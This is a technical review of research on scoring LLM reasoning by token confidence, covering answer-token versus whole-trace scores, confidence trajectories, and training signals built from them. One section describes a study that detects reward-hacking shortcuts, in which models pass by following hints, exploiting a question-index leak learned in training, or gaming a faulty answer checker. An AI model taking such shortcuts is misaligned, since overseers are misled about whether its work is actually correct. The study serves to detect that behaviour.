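A RewardMATH problem in Du and colleagues' paper shows how a wrong solution can be easier to predict than a correct one. The problem is to evaluate 441 + 2(21)(19) + 361. The correct solution uses the fact that 441 and 361 are the squares of 21 and 19 to rewrite the sum as (21 + 19)², which gives 1600. One wrong solution starts with the same two sentences but calculates 2(21)(19) as 800 instead of 798 and gets 1602. Its only surprising tokens are the one or two in the number 800. The correct solution takes a less obvious route, and each unexpected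 step lowers its average token probability.

The benchmark may also favour wrong solutions. Four of the reward models that Du and colleagues compared also scored below 10%, even though they were trained specifically to judge solutions.

Answer confidence is less sensitive to the writer's style because the boxed answer is usually a number or a short expression. Selecting by answer confidence still led to a wrong solution almost three times out of four. Larger Qwen models did better, selecting the right solution 32.71% of the time at 14 billion parameters and 40.17% at 32 billion, though the 72-billion model scored slightly lower than the 32-billion one, at 38.51%. Across eight Qwen and Llama models, the correlation between solving MATH problems and scoring well on RewardMATH was 0.83. Formatting may account for part of the result, since several wrong solutions in the printed example give their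 answer without a box. If a missing box lowered the score, it would help rule out those solutions for a reason unrelated to mathematics.

The mismatch between writer and scorer cannot explain the gap on MATH500, because Qwen scored its own solutions there. Du and colleagues attribute the gap to the many tokens in the perplexity calculation that have no bearing on the answer. This explains why perplexity is a weak score, but not obviously why choosing by it does worse than an ordinary attempt. Perhaps choosing the most predictable of 16 solutions tends to select short or repetitive ones. Averages over fewer tokens vary more, so short solutions are more likely to have extreme scores.

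Du and colleagues found that a Llama model learned more from correct solutions with low answer scores than from those with high scores. They sampled 30 solutions to each training problem, kept only the correct ones, and trained the model on either the most or the least confident of them. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the least confident solutions.

### RENT's test of nine token selections

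Prabhudesai and colleagues varied the span more finely. They computed the correlation between accuracy and negative entropy on three datasets, each time averaging the entropy over a different selection of tokens:

- the first or the last of several equal chunks of the response
- the last few tokens, such as the last ten
- the same number of tokens chosen at random
- everything after the marker that closes the model's thinking
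- everything after `\boxed{`
- the tokens of the final answer, either where they last occur or everywhere they occur
- everything after an equals sign

Most token selections correlated positively with accuracy. The last chunk did much better than the first, but both selections limited to the answer's tokens did poorly. Prabhudesai and colleagues call this counterintuitive and conclude that lowering the entropy of the final answer alone is not enough.

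The June 2025 version of their paper contradicts itself on this point. Its introduction states that the correlation is strongest for tokens near the end of the reasoning, "especially those corresponding to the final answer". The caption of the results chart instead says it is strongest for the last few tokens of the response. The two descriptions are easy to confuse because the last ten tokens usually include the answer, along with the words that introduce it and whatever follows. The test is better evidence than the introduction's summary, and it counts against scoring the answer alone.

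These correlations describe the model before training, and RENT itself does not use the result, since its reward covers every token.

### The tail of the trace and its weakest stretch

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, tested spans between the whole trace and the answer. They define confidence at one token through the $k$ most likely tokens at that position:

$$C_t=-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_t^{(j)}$$

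Like self-certainty, $C_t$ is high when the less likely tokens have very little probability, but it ignores all but the top of the vocabulary. Fu and colleagues turn it into a score for the trace in several ways:

- The mean score averages $C_t$ over every token.
- The head score averages it over the first 10% of tokens.
- The tail score averages it over the last 2,048 tokens or the last 10%.
- The lowest-group score slides a window of, for example, 2,048 tokens along the trace, averages $C_t$ within each window, and keeps the lowest average.

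The lowest-group score is meant for traces in which the reasoning breaks down at one point. Five hundred low-confidence tokens barely change the mean of a 20,000-token trace, but they can make up a quarter of a 2,000-token window and lower its mean much more.

Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 traces for each problem and drew 512 of them at random 64 times. In each draw, they weighted each trace's vote by its confidence, using either all 512 traces or only the most confident 10%. The table shows accuracy averaged over 23 combinations of a model and a benchmark. The models had between 8 and 120 billion parameters, and the benchmarks were four sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

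| Score | All 512 traces vote | Top 10% vote |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain majority) | 83.0% | – |
| Head, first 10% | 83.0% | 81.9% |
| Mean | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| Lowest group, 2,048 tokens | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Tail, last 2,048 tokens | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| Tail, last 10% | 83.1% | 84.6% |

The choice of which tokens to score makes almost no difference when all traces vote, as in Du and colleagues' weighted vote. It matters more when traces are filtered by confidence. Keeping the traces with the most confident endings raised accuracy, but keeping those with the most confident openings lowered it, presumably because early tokens mostly restate the problem and plan an approach.

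The tail's advantage over the mean is only 0.6 or 0.7 points. The test uses 30 AIME problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Drawing the traces 64 times reduces sampling noise but does not add problems. The result is weak evidence for preferring the tail to the whole trace, although it is consistent with the other evidence that late tokens matter more than early ones.

Results also vary widely around these averages. On HMMT 2025, a student mathematics tournament, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 69.6% with plain voting to 84.3% when only the top 10% of traces by mean confidence voted. The same filter lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 80.3% on the same problems. Filtering by the confidence of the last 2,048 tokens lowered it to 88.9%, and filtering by the lowest group confidence lowered it only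 to 92.0%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to cases where confidence concentrates on a wrong answer.

The lowest-group score can be computed while the model is still writing, so low-scoring traces can be stopped early. Fu and colleagues let 16 traces finish, set a threshold from their scores, and stopped any later trace as soon as the score of its current window fell below that threshold. They also stopped sampling once the votes agreed. The strict version of this method used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than plain voting on the competition problems. Accuracy was mostly equal or better, with small losses in a few cases.

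None of this tests the answer tokens on their own. The distilled Qwen model's traces on the 2024 AIME average about 23,000 tokens, based on the reported token counts. The last 2,048 tokens are about 9% of that, but still hundreds of times as long as the answer, an integer of at most three digits.

### A classifier that reads only confidence

*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* trains a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict whether a trace ends in a right answer, so the search for informative tokens doesn't depend on a formula fixed in advance. The network's only input is up to 2,048 confidence values from the end of the trace, computed as Fu and colleagues' $C_t$ with $k=20$. The traces come from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 128 traces per question and 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks.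 All traces for a question go into the same data split, so NeuralConf is tested on questions that were not in its training data.

The study also moved a 64-token window along the trace to separate the effect of position from that of length. Confidence in windows near the end generally predicted correctness better than confidence in earlier windows. Confidence over the last tokens of the trace also predicted correctness better than confidence over the same number of tokens at the start, across a broad range of lengths.

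Tokens well before the end also carried useful information. NeuralConf generally improved as its input grew from the last 4 values to the last 2,048. A plain average over the tail often stopped improving at moderate lengths, and sometimes got worse. An average gives a dip in confidence 50 tokens from the end the same weight as one 1,500 tokens back, while a trained network can learn to treat them differently. The loss from averaging is a reason not to score only the answer, because an answer score discards everything the network gained from the longer input.

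Weighting votes by NeuralConf's scores raised accuracy only slightly, from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH, and from 81.7% to 82.4% on science and mathematics questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. These gains amount to about one or two of the 300 test questions on each benchmark. On ReClor, a multiple-choice benchmark with deliberately tempting wrong options, confidence from the 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted correctness only slightly better than chance, while confidence from a 7-billion-parameter model did considerably better. NeuralConf can help identify which tokens carry information about correctness, but it can't serve as a label-free reward because its training requires correct answers.

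### Comparing attempts at the same question

A pooled AUROC can hide whether a score separates right from wrong attempts at the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, propose a direct measure of that ability, which they call within-question discrimination (WQD). For each question $q$, let $R_q^+$ be the right responses and $R_q^-$ the wrong ones. The measure takes every pair of one right and one wrong response to the same question and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence $c$:

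$$\mathrm{WQD}=\frac{\sum_q\sum_{i\in R_q^+}\sum_{j\in R_q^-}\mathbb 1[c_i>c_j]}{\sum_q|R_q^+|\,|R_q^-|}$$

Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong produce no pairs. With 30 responses per question, a question that the model gets right half the time produces 225 pairs, and a question with only one right response produces 29.

Taubenfeld and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Every response to an easy question gets a confidence score of 0.95, and every response to a hard one gets 0.05. The score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that responses with a given confidence are right exactly that often. If there are as many easy questions as hard ones, its AUROC across all responses is also 0.95. But it can't help choose between responses to the same question, because they all get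 the same score. It would also have no effect as a reward in GRPO, because every trace's score would equal the group's mean.

They then tested four real scores on nine models and four benchmarks. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, measured after a rescaling that corrects general over- or underconfidence. The last column shows how many unweighted votes it took to match the accuracy of ten confidence-weighted votes.

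| Score | Calibration error | WQD | Plain votes to match ten weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Whole-response probability, length-normalised | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for voting. Ranking the four scores by WQD gave the same order as ranking them by usefulness for voting, though even the highest WQD was not far above chance (50%).

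The whole-response score is a length-normalised probability. Wang, Wei and colleagues tried the same score in 2022, and it hardly changed the vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues got a larger gain from it by passing the scores for each question through a softmax with a tuned temperature, which enlarges small differences. Ten weighted votes did as well as 14.6 unweighted ones with that step and 13.1 without it. GRPO also enlarges small differences within one question, so WQD is more relevant to a training reward than calibration or a pooled correlation.

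The comparison doesn't include a score limited to the answer tokens, so it can't show whether scoring the answer works better than scoring the whole trace. But in both this comparison and Du and colleagues' best-of-16 test, asking the model for a verdict worked better than using whole-trace probability.

### Why the two tests of answer confidence disagree

Answer confidence was the best training-free score in Du and colleagues' tests but one of the worst token selections in Prabhudesai and colleagues'. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the two groups compared answer confidence with different things. Du and colleagues compared it with confidence over the whole trace and never tested the last chunk. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared it with confidence over the last chunk, and the closest they came to scoring the whole trace was scoring a random selection of tokens.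 Both main findings would hold if the last chunk were the best span to score, followed by the answer and then the whole trace.

Whether a model scores its own text or text from another source explains at most part of the difference. It probably accounts for the size of the gap on RewardMATH, where differences in style distort perplexity. But on MATH500, Qwen scored its own solutions, as the models in RENT's test presumably did, and answer confidence still did much better than perplexity.

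The choice between probability and entropy could matter more. Suppose that after some reasoning a model gives "12" a probability of 0.9 and "15" a probability of 0.1. One trace ends on "12" and another, by chance, on "15". The entropy is 0.33 nats in both cases, but the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. CRew can therefore detect an answer to which the model gives a low probability, while RENT's measure cannot. The difference should be largest on RewardMATH, where another model may have written an answer that Qwen would almost never give. It is probably small on a model's own traces, since the reasoning has usually stated the result before the model fills in the box.

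Pooling questions could reverse the ranking of the two spans. In both of their tests, Du and colleagues choose among solutions to the same problem, whereas Prabhudesai and colleagues report one correlation per dataset, which apparently mixes easy and hard questions. In a hypothetical dataset, half the questions are easy, with 90% of attempts right, and half are hard, with 10% right. In this dataset, confidence in the last chunk is always high on easy questions and low on hard ones, whether or not the attempt is right, while answer confidence is high for 70% of right attempts and 30% of wrong ones at both difficulty levels.

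| | Correlation with accuracy, all attempts | Chance of ranking right above wrong on one question |
|---|---|---|
| Last chunk | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Answer tokens | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Ties count as half in the last column. The last chunk has twice the correlation but is useless for choosing between attempts at the same question. Real data will be less extreme, but the direction of the bias is plausible, because a hard problem is likely to raise entropy throughout the reasoning. But pooling cannot fully explain why late tokens do well, because Fu and colleagues' votes were only among traces for the same problem, and the tail beat the head there too.

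The exact boundaries of the span are the hardest candidate to assess. CRew includes everything inside the box, even the commands and brackets used to write a fraction. Two of RENT's selections match the answer's tokens, while a third runs from `\boxed{` to the end of the response, including the closing bracket and anything after it. When an answer has three or four tokens, adding or dropping one can change the average considerably. A span that starts one token late misses the first digit, where competing answers often differ.

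Pooling and the different comparisons seem the most likely explanations, since either could produce the disagreement without any study being wrong. The difference between probability and entropy may add to it. An experiment could separate these causes by taking one model's own traces, computing probability and entropy over the answer, the last chunk and the whole trace, and reporting within-question discrimination for all six scores. Until someone does this, the best evidence for training is Du and colleagues' best-of-16 result, which favours the answer over the whole trace within the same question, but only for one 7-billion-parameter model on one benchmark. None of these studies compares the answer with the last chunk within the same question.

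## Answers that are certain because the reasoning has already settled them

By the time a model writes its final answer, the reasoning has usually stated the result already. If the answer only repeats that result, a high probability on the answer tokens is weak evidence that the result is right. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reasoning usually states its result before the answer span begins.
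2. The model then copies that result into the answer span.
3. Copying is nearly certain whether the result is right or wrong.
4. Answer confidence therefore measures whether the reasoning has settled on a result, not whether the result is right.

This is how a reward on the answer tokens can come to favour an arbitrary answer.

If copying were perfect, $p(a\mid r,x)$ would be 1 for the answer that the reasoning $r$ states and 0 for every other answer. The model could still be uncertain, but all of its uncertainty would lie in which chain of reasoning it writes. The earlier example of nine chains comes close to this. The variance of the event "the model answers 12" is 0.238 × 0.762, or 0.181, and it splits into two parts:

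$$\underbrace{0.181}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{0.141}_{\text{which chain}}+\underbrace{0.040}_{\text{left after the chain}}$$

The answer confidence of a single trace reflects only the second part, which is 22% of the total here and would be zero if the model copied perfectly.

### Does the answer copy the reasoning?

When small models do arithmetic, their final answer almost always matches the last number in their reasoning. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, had three models of one to two billion parameters attempt 500 GSM8K problems. The two numbers matched in 96% to 97% of all cases, and in 90% to 96% of cases where the final answer was wrong.

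A match does not prove that the model copied the number, because the last number is usually the result of a calculation that the model could have repeated. Liu therefore took problems that each model had solved, edited the numbers in the model's reasoning, and had the model complete the answer. The table shows how often each model still answered correctly.

| Edit to the reasoning | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
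|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier numbers wrong, correct result kept | 100% | 99% | 58% |
| Earlier numbers right, result replaced by a wrong number | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Text cut off before the result first appears | 40% | 18% | 6% |

Gemma's figures are low partly because it handled the test format badly. Even with unedited reasoning, it gave the right answer only about 60% of the time. The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative. Qwen finished the calculation in 40% of cases when there was no result to copy, but in only 8% when a wrong number replaced the result.

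The copying depends on more than the number's position. When Liu added a wrong number after "the answer is", Qwen and Llama copied it almost 90% of the time, but when it followed "Note", Qwen copied it 21% of the time and Llama 34%.

Larger models are less likely to copy a wrong answer stated at the end of correct reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models reasoning of this kind. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters copied the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in 1%.

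This finding weakens the second premise less than it appears to. In Garcia's test, the stated result conflicts with the steps, but in an ordinary trace it usually follows from them. In that case, a model that recalculates will give the same answer as a model that copies the stated result, and with similar certainty, so recalculating helps only if the error is in the last line.

The answer can also differ from the one the reasoning gives because another answer is more likely as text. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) studies this in a task where the model decodes a word letter by letter and then joins the letters. If the steps give S, T, A and Z, the model may write "STAY", a far more likely word. It can also replace a correctly decoded but unusual word with a common one for the same reason.

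In longer reasoning traces, the model tends to settle on its result well before the answer span. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) compares the trial answer after each step with the answer the model eventually gives. Across five reasoning models and five benchmarks, 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the first match. These percentages somewhat overstate how early models settle, because the first match can be a lucky guess that the model drops and later returns to.

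### More confident after reasoning, right or wrong

The copying experiments recorded which answer the model gave, not how probable it was. The most direct evidence for the third premise comes from *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025). It tested seven models on the MMLU questions, which cover 57 subjects, telling them to answer immediately in one run and to reason first in the other. It then compared the probability each model assigned to its chosen option in the two runs. All seven models were more confident after reasoning, and the increase was larger when the chosen option was wrong.

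Reasoning also improved accuracy, so some of the extra confidence might have been justified. To check, Fu, Conde and colleagues looked separately at the questions on which a model chose the same option under both instructions. Accuracy on those questions is identical, so any change in calibration error must come from the confidence. Reasoning made the models more certain of these unchanged answers, and the error rose for all seven, from 0.06 to 0.21 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

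None of these models was trained to reason at length the way later models were, and they answered by choosing one letter from a short list. The effect may be larger or smaller in a current model that has to produce a number.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 cases, and their calibration improved as the reasoning went on. This does not contradict the findings above, because the study measured the confidence a model states when asked, not the probability of its answer tokens. A model can copy "12" with a probability of 0.99 and then put its confidence at 60%. The result suggests that late reasoning holds useful information about correctness, which a score could use by asking the model to judge its answer,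 as Jang and colleagues do with P(True).

### Why answer confidence still beats chance

CRew used answer confidence to pick right solutions well above chance, which would be impossible if copying were equally certain in every trace. The third premise is therefore true only in a weaker form, that copying is nearly certain in most traces but not equally certain in all of them. In one example from Fu, Conde and colleagues, a model reasoned coherently to a wrong option and gave it a probability of 94%, whereas after correct reasoning the probability was typically above 99%. Small differences can be enough because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. If every right answer had a probability of 0.999 and every wrong one 0.99, the AUROC would be 1.

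The remaining differences in answer confidence probably arise where the reasoning has not fully settled the answer, for example because it mentions two candidate results or corrects itself shortly before the end. A model may well do this more often when its reasoning is going wrong. If so, answer confidence measures how firmly the reasoning has settled on one answer, which is some evidence that the answer is correct.

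Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, report measurements that fit this account. They took 480 traces by an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the 2024 AIME and cut each one just before every occurrence of the word "Wait". At each cut they had the model complete a trial answer and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Trial answers with higher confidence were more often correct, but confidence was more strongly related to whether the trial answer matched the model's final answer. These figures pool 30 problems of different difficulty, so part of the link with correctness may reflect which problems were easy.

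The copying argument may also explain why the entropy of the answer tokens correlated poorly with accuracy in RENT's token test. If most answers have entropy close to zero, there is little variation to correlate with accuracy.

The argument holds only as a warning about optimisation. In traces that a model wrote without any reward for confidence, commitment tends to be correlated with correctness. Rewarding commitment does nothing to preserve that correlation.

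### Measuring confidence before the reasoning is complete

One response is to measure confidence in the answer earlier, while the reasoning could still change it. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, do this as follows:

1. The model writes a complete trace, which ends in an answer $a^*$.
2. They cut the reasoning at eleven points: 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its length.
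3. At each point they prompt the model to give its final answer immediately, and they repeat this several times.
4. The confidence $c_i$ at point $i$ is the share of these forced answers that agree with $a^*$. The eleven values form the confidence trajectory.
5. They compute the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the confidence values and their position in the sequence. It compares rank orders only and is 1 if confidence rises at every step.
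6. If $\rho$ is below 0.4, they call the trace prematurely confident. Otherwise they call its confidence progressive.

The first value, $c_0$, is the chance that the model gives $a^*$ with no reasoning at all, which is not the marginal probability.

A low $\rho$ is an imperfect sign of high early confidence. A trajectory that climbs steadily from 0.90 to 1 has a $\rho$ of 1 and counts as progressive, although the model was almost certain from the start. Trajectories in which confidence fluctuates randomly around 0.1 for ten points, then jumps to 1 at the final point, have an average $\rho$ of 0.25. Most of these would count as premature, although the model committed as late as possible.

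Gai and colleagues then tested whether premature confidence is associated with bad reasoning. They collected traces from two 32-billion-parameter models on four benchmarks: CSQA (commonsense questions), GPQA (graduate-level science), LSAT (questions from the American law school admission test) and MuSR (puzzles that require several pieces of evidence from a long story). They used OpenAI's o3-mini to split each trace into single statements and check them against the question and the earlier statements. It flagged misreadings, ignored evidence, contradictions, unsupported claims and final answers that did not follow from the reasoning.

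| Benchmark | Flaws per trace, premature | Flaws per trace, progressive | Traces with any flaw, premature | Traces with any flaw, progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% | 16.2% |
| GPQA | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| LSAT | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% | about 94% |
| MuSR | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% | 63.3% |

Premature traces have only about 11% more flaws on GPQA and 9% more on MuSR, which on MuSR is one extra flaw in every eleven traces. At some other thresholds, premature traces on MuSR have fewer flaws. The claim that premature confidence "strongly predicts" flawed reasoning is fair for CSQA and perhaps for LSAT, but not for GPQA or MuSR.

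Wrong answers tend to come with flawed reasoning, so Gai and colleagues repeated the comparison on correct answers only. With the threshold at 0.5, 12.5% of the premature CSQA traces had a flaw, against 3.7% of the progressive ones, the widest CSQA gap at any threshold they tried. The shares were 10.0% and 4.8% at 0.4, and 5.9% and 4.9% at 0.75. On GPQA, they were 71.4% and 56.8% at 0.4, and 64.5% and 61.0% at 0.5. Premature traces were flawed more often in each case, so wrong answers do not explain the whole pattern, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on the threshold.

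The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. In a CSQA question about what committing murder could prevent someone from doing, the model wrote that murder does not prevent a person from going to jail but causes it, and then answered "go to jail". The model did not copy this answer from its reasoning. If it had settled on the answer in advance, a score on the answer tokens could be high despite the contradiction.

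Not all of the auditor's flags are convincing. Another question asks which idea James might not like. The model reasoned that James would probably favour the "control model" and answered "manual". Gai and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but ruling out an idea that James would favour is a sensible way to answer the question. They use the case to illustrate premature confidence because the forced answers agreed with "manual" at least 92% of the time from the start. But the model may just as well have reached a reasonable answer immediately and given a reasonable explanation.

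Replacing o3-mini with DeepSeek-R1 narrowed the gap on CSQA to 9.6 percentage points (30.0% against 20.4%). On the other three benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 found a flaw in about 90% or more of the traces, so the share of flawed traces no longer distinguished the two groups.

### Rewarding confidence that rises

Gai and colleagues also turned the trajectory into a training signal, which they call progressive confidence shaping. Training uses six cut points, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%, with a fixed weight for each:

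$$w=(0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5)$$

The method multiplies each confidence value by its weight, adds up the products, and subtracts the result from the advantage that GRPO has already computed:

$$\tilde A=\hat A-\eta\sum_{k=1}^{6}w_k c_k$$

The coefficient $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. High confidence lowers the advantage early in the trace and raises it late in the trace.

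The abstract describes the method as using "no external labels". This is true of the trajectories in the flaw study, which measure agreement with the model's own final answer, but not of the training experiments. In those experiments, $c_k$ is the share of forced answers that match the known correct answer or, for the mathematics and science tasks, a probability read directly from the model's output. GRPO's ordinary reward also checks the final answer, so training uses correct answers twice. The method's reward is therefore not intrinsic, but it does not need people or another model to mark individual reasoning steps, which is probably what "no external labels" means.

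Gai and colleagues give three reasons for this choice. It avoids having to decide whether two differently written answers are equivalent, it reuses the existing answer checker, and it gives partial credit to failed attempts that came close to the correct answer along the way.

The weights add up to zero, so only changes in confidence count. A few possible trajectories show the effect:

| Agreement with the correct answer at the six points | Change in the advantage |
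|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (right from the start) | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 (never right) | 0 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 (steady rise) | +0.7η |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (jump halfway) | +0.9η |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 (right, then abandoned) | +0.4η |

Despite the method's name, a sudden jump halfway is rewarded more than a steady rise. The second row shows a more serious limitation. If a model commits to a wrong answer before it starts reasoning, agreement with the correct answer stays at zero, so the adjustment is also zero. Premature confidence in a wrong answer is the error described in the copying argument, yet only the ordinary correctness reward discourages it.

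The largest gains came on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. On puzzles with four numbers of up to 30 and targets of up to 100, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 19.1% on the first attempt after ordinary GRPO and 61.1% after the modified training. The share of traces with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%.

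Part of the 42-point gain on the harder puzzles comes from partial credit for near misses. When Gai and colleagues applied the adjustment only to attempts with a correct final answer, accuracy was 24 points above ordinary GRPO, so partial credit accounts for the other 18.

These figures warrant caution for two reasons. In the appendix, ordinary GRPO scores about 30% on the harder puzzles, not 19.1%, which would make the gain smaller. The appendix also gives $\eta$ as 0.01 for these puzzles, so the adjustment can be at most 0.009, while one success among eight attempts has an ordinary advantage of about 2.5. An adjustment this small can still matter when all eight attempts fail, because it is then the only signal from the reward. It is harder to see how it would add 24 points when failed attempts don't receive it. Repeated training runs would be a useful check.

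The gains on competition mathematics are modest. On the 2025 AIME, the number of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 11 of 30 (36.7%) to 13 (43.3%). On a 30-problem set from HMMT, the number rose from 3 to 5, but Gai and colleagues had used the same competition to choose which training checkpoint to evaluate. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model are more reliable because they come from 500 test problems. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 32.2% to 35.1%.

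A label-free version would measure agreement with the model's own final answer during training, as the flaw study does. It would respond to early commitment to a wrong answer, but it would also reward any trace in which agreement starts low and ends high, including one that gradually reaches a wrong answer. The training experiments do not test this version.

### Early commitment as a sign of a shortcut

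Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, use early commitment to detect shortcuts, and their method does not require correct answers to compute its score. They call a trace a shortcut if its answer passes only because of a hint in the question or a fault in the answer checker. They created three such situations for mathematics:

- The prompt claims that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number, and the number is correct.
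- The question's index number is always the correct answer, and reinforcement learning has taught the model to exploit this.
- The answer checker used in training also accepts any number divisible by 5.

In the first two situations, a trace counts as a shortcut if the model gets the question right with the hint and wrong without it. In the third, it counts as a shortcut if the answer passes the faulty checker but would fail a sound one. This means nobody has to judge the written reasoning, which can look plausible whether or not the model took a shortcut.

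To score a trace, Zhang and colleagues interrupt it after every reasoning step, force the model to begin its answer, and take the negative entropy of the distribution over the first answer token. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is large if the model was certain early on. The table gives the AUROC for separating shortcuts from honest solutions, across three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

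| Source of the shortcut | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Openly stated hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Hidden hint | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Faulty checker | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

Detection works well for mathematics but only moderately for code. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the code answers. Long answers seem particularly likely to make a score less reliable if it uses only the first token.

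GPT-4o, which read the written reasoning instead, was worse at detecting shortcuts in mathematics. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed shortcuts and false alarms, was between 0.59 and 0.66. The confidence score had an F1 between 0.73 and 0.95, although Zhang and colleagues had tuned its threshold on labelled examples.

They also tried replacing entropy with the probability of the correct answer. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, this was the best measure for hidden hints, with an AUROC of 0.947. With the faulty checker, its AUROC fell to 0.100, far below chance, because the shortcut leads to wrong answers and the probability of the correct answer stays low however certain the model's answer is. Gai and colleagues' training signal has the same weakness, because it also measures agreement with the correct answer.

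### Training a model to predict its own confidence

Hosseini and colleagues draw a different practical conclusion from early certainty, which is that further reasoning rarely helps. The Nemotron model wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after reaching a confidence of 0.95 in its trial answer. They gave each cut a value of 1 if further reasoning corrected a wrong trial answer, −1 if it spoiled a right one, and 0 otherwise. The average value was highest at low confidence and close to zero at high confidence.

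Their method, ConfSFT, trains the model to predict its confidence in the trial answer. At each cut, they convert the measured confidence into a percentage, rounded up to the next multiple of 2. They append the beginning of a sentence about the model's confidence in its answer so far, and train the model to complete it with that percentage. After each round, they collect new traces and confidence values from the updated model. Training uses 600 problems and doesn't require their correct answers.

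After training, the models' reasoning became shorter, even though nobody asks them for their confidence when they solve new problems and they do not write percentages in their reasoning. Averaged over five benchmarks, four models wrote 10% to 19% fewer tokens, while their accuracy changed by about one point at most.

This objective does not reward early certainty. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\log p(\ell_t\mid x,\ y_{<t},\ \text{start of the confidence sentence}),$$

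where $\ell_t$ is the measured percentage and $y_{<t}$ is the reasoning before the cut. Only the tokens of the percentage count. If the measured confidence is 20%, the model lowers its loss by predicting 20%, and a prediction of 98% raises it. A model that was always certain would have an easy prediction task, but the update cannot favour such a model directly, because it treats the reasoning and the measured confidence as fixed data.

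ConfSFT therefore does not directly oppose the training that Gai and colleagues propose. Their training changes the shape of the trajectory, while ConfSFT teaches the model to report where it is on the trajectory. ConfSFT could still affect the shape indirectly. Traces could become shorter because the model stops sooner after it becomes certain, or because it becomes certain sooner, and a token count cannot distinguish the two. The proportions of planning, calculating, checking and other kinds of reasoning stayed roughly the same, so the model did not simply drop its final checks.

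The reduction in reasoning length depends on the content of the predictions. It disappeared when Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the percentages among the training examples. Training with the real percentages shortened one model's reasoning by 12% and another's by 10%. Replacing them with a right-or-wrong label, which unlike the percentages requires correct answers, made the first model's reasoning 6% longer and the second's 3% shorter.

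Rules that stop the model as soon as it is confident carry a more obvious risk, because the model can be confident and wrong. When Hosseini and colleagues tested DEER, an earlier method of this kind, on the same Nemotron model, accuracy on the programming benchmark HumanEval fell from 89.7% to 47.1%. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) let the user choose an acceptable rate of wrong answers from early stopping, then set the confidence threshold accordingly, using a validation set with known answers. They found that the threshold needed for a given error rate varied widely between confidence measures, so a fixed value such as 0.95 can give very different error rates depending on the measure. A second threshold ends the reasoning if confidence is not rising fast enough, which they take as a sign that the model will not solve the problem.

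### Early certainty on easy questions

A model can reasonably be certain of the answer to 7 × 8 before it writes any reasoning. Its confidence starts high and stays there throughout the trace, but so does the confidence of a model that follows a hint or repeats a common misconception. We can't distinguish these cases from the confidence trajectory without the correct answer or a second run with the hint removed.

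The starting point of the trajectory depends mainly on the question. At 0% there is no reasoning yet, so the forced answers come from the same distribution for every attempt. Gai and colleagues' training compares these answers with the correct one, so $c_1$ is the same for every attempt at a question, apart from sampling noise. This value gets the largest early weight, but it cannot distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

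Their objective does not penalize a correct trace on an easy question, since a flat trajectory leaves the advantage unchanged. In principle, though, training could encourage unnecessary detours. Suppose the model would answer correctly at once, but the opening of its reasoning temporarily makes the forced answers wrong, so that agreement runs 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The advantage then rises by 0.4η.

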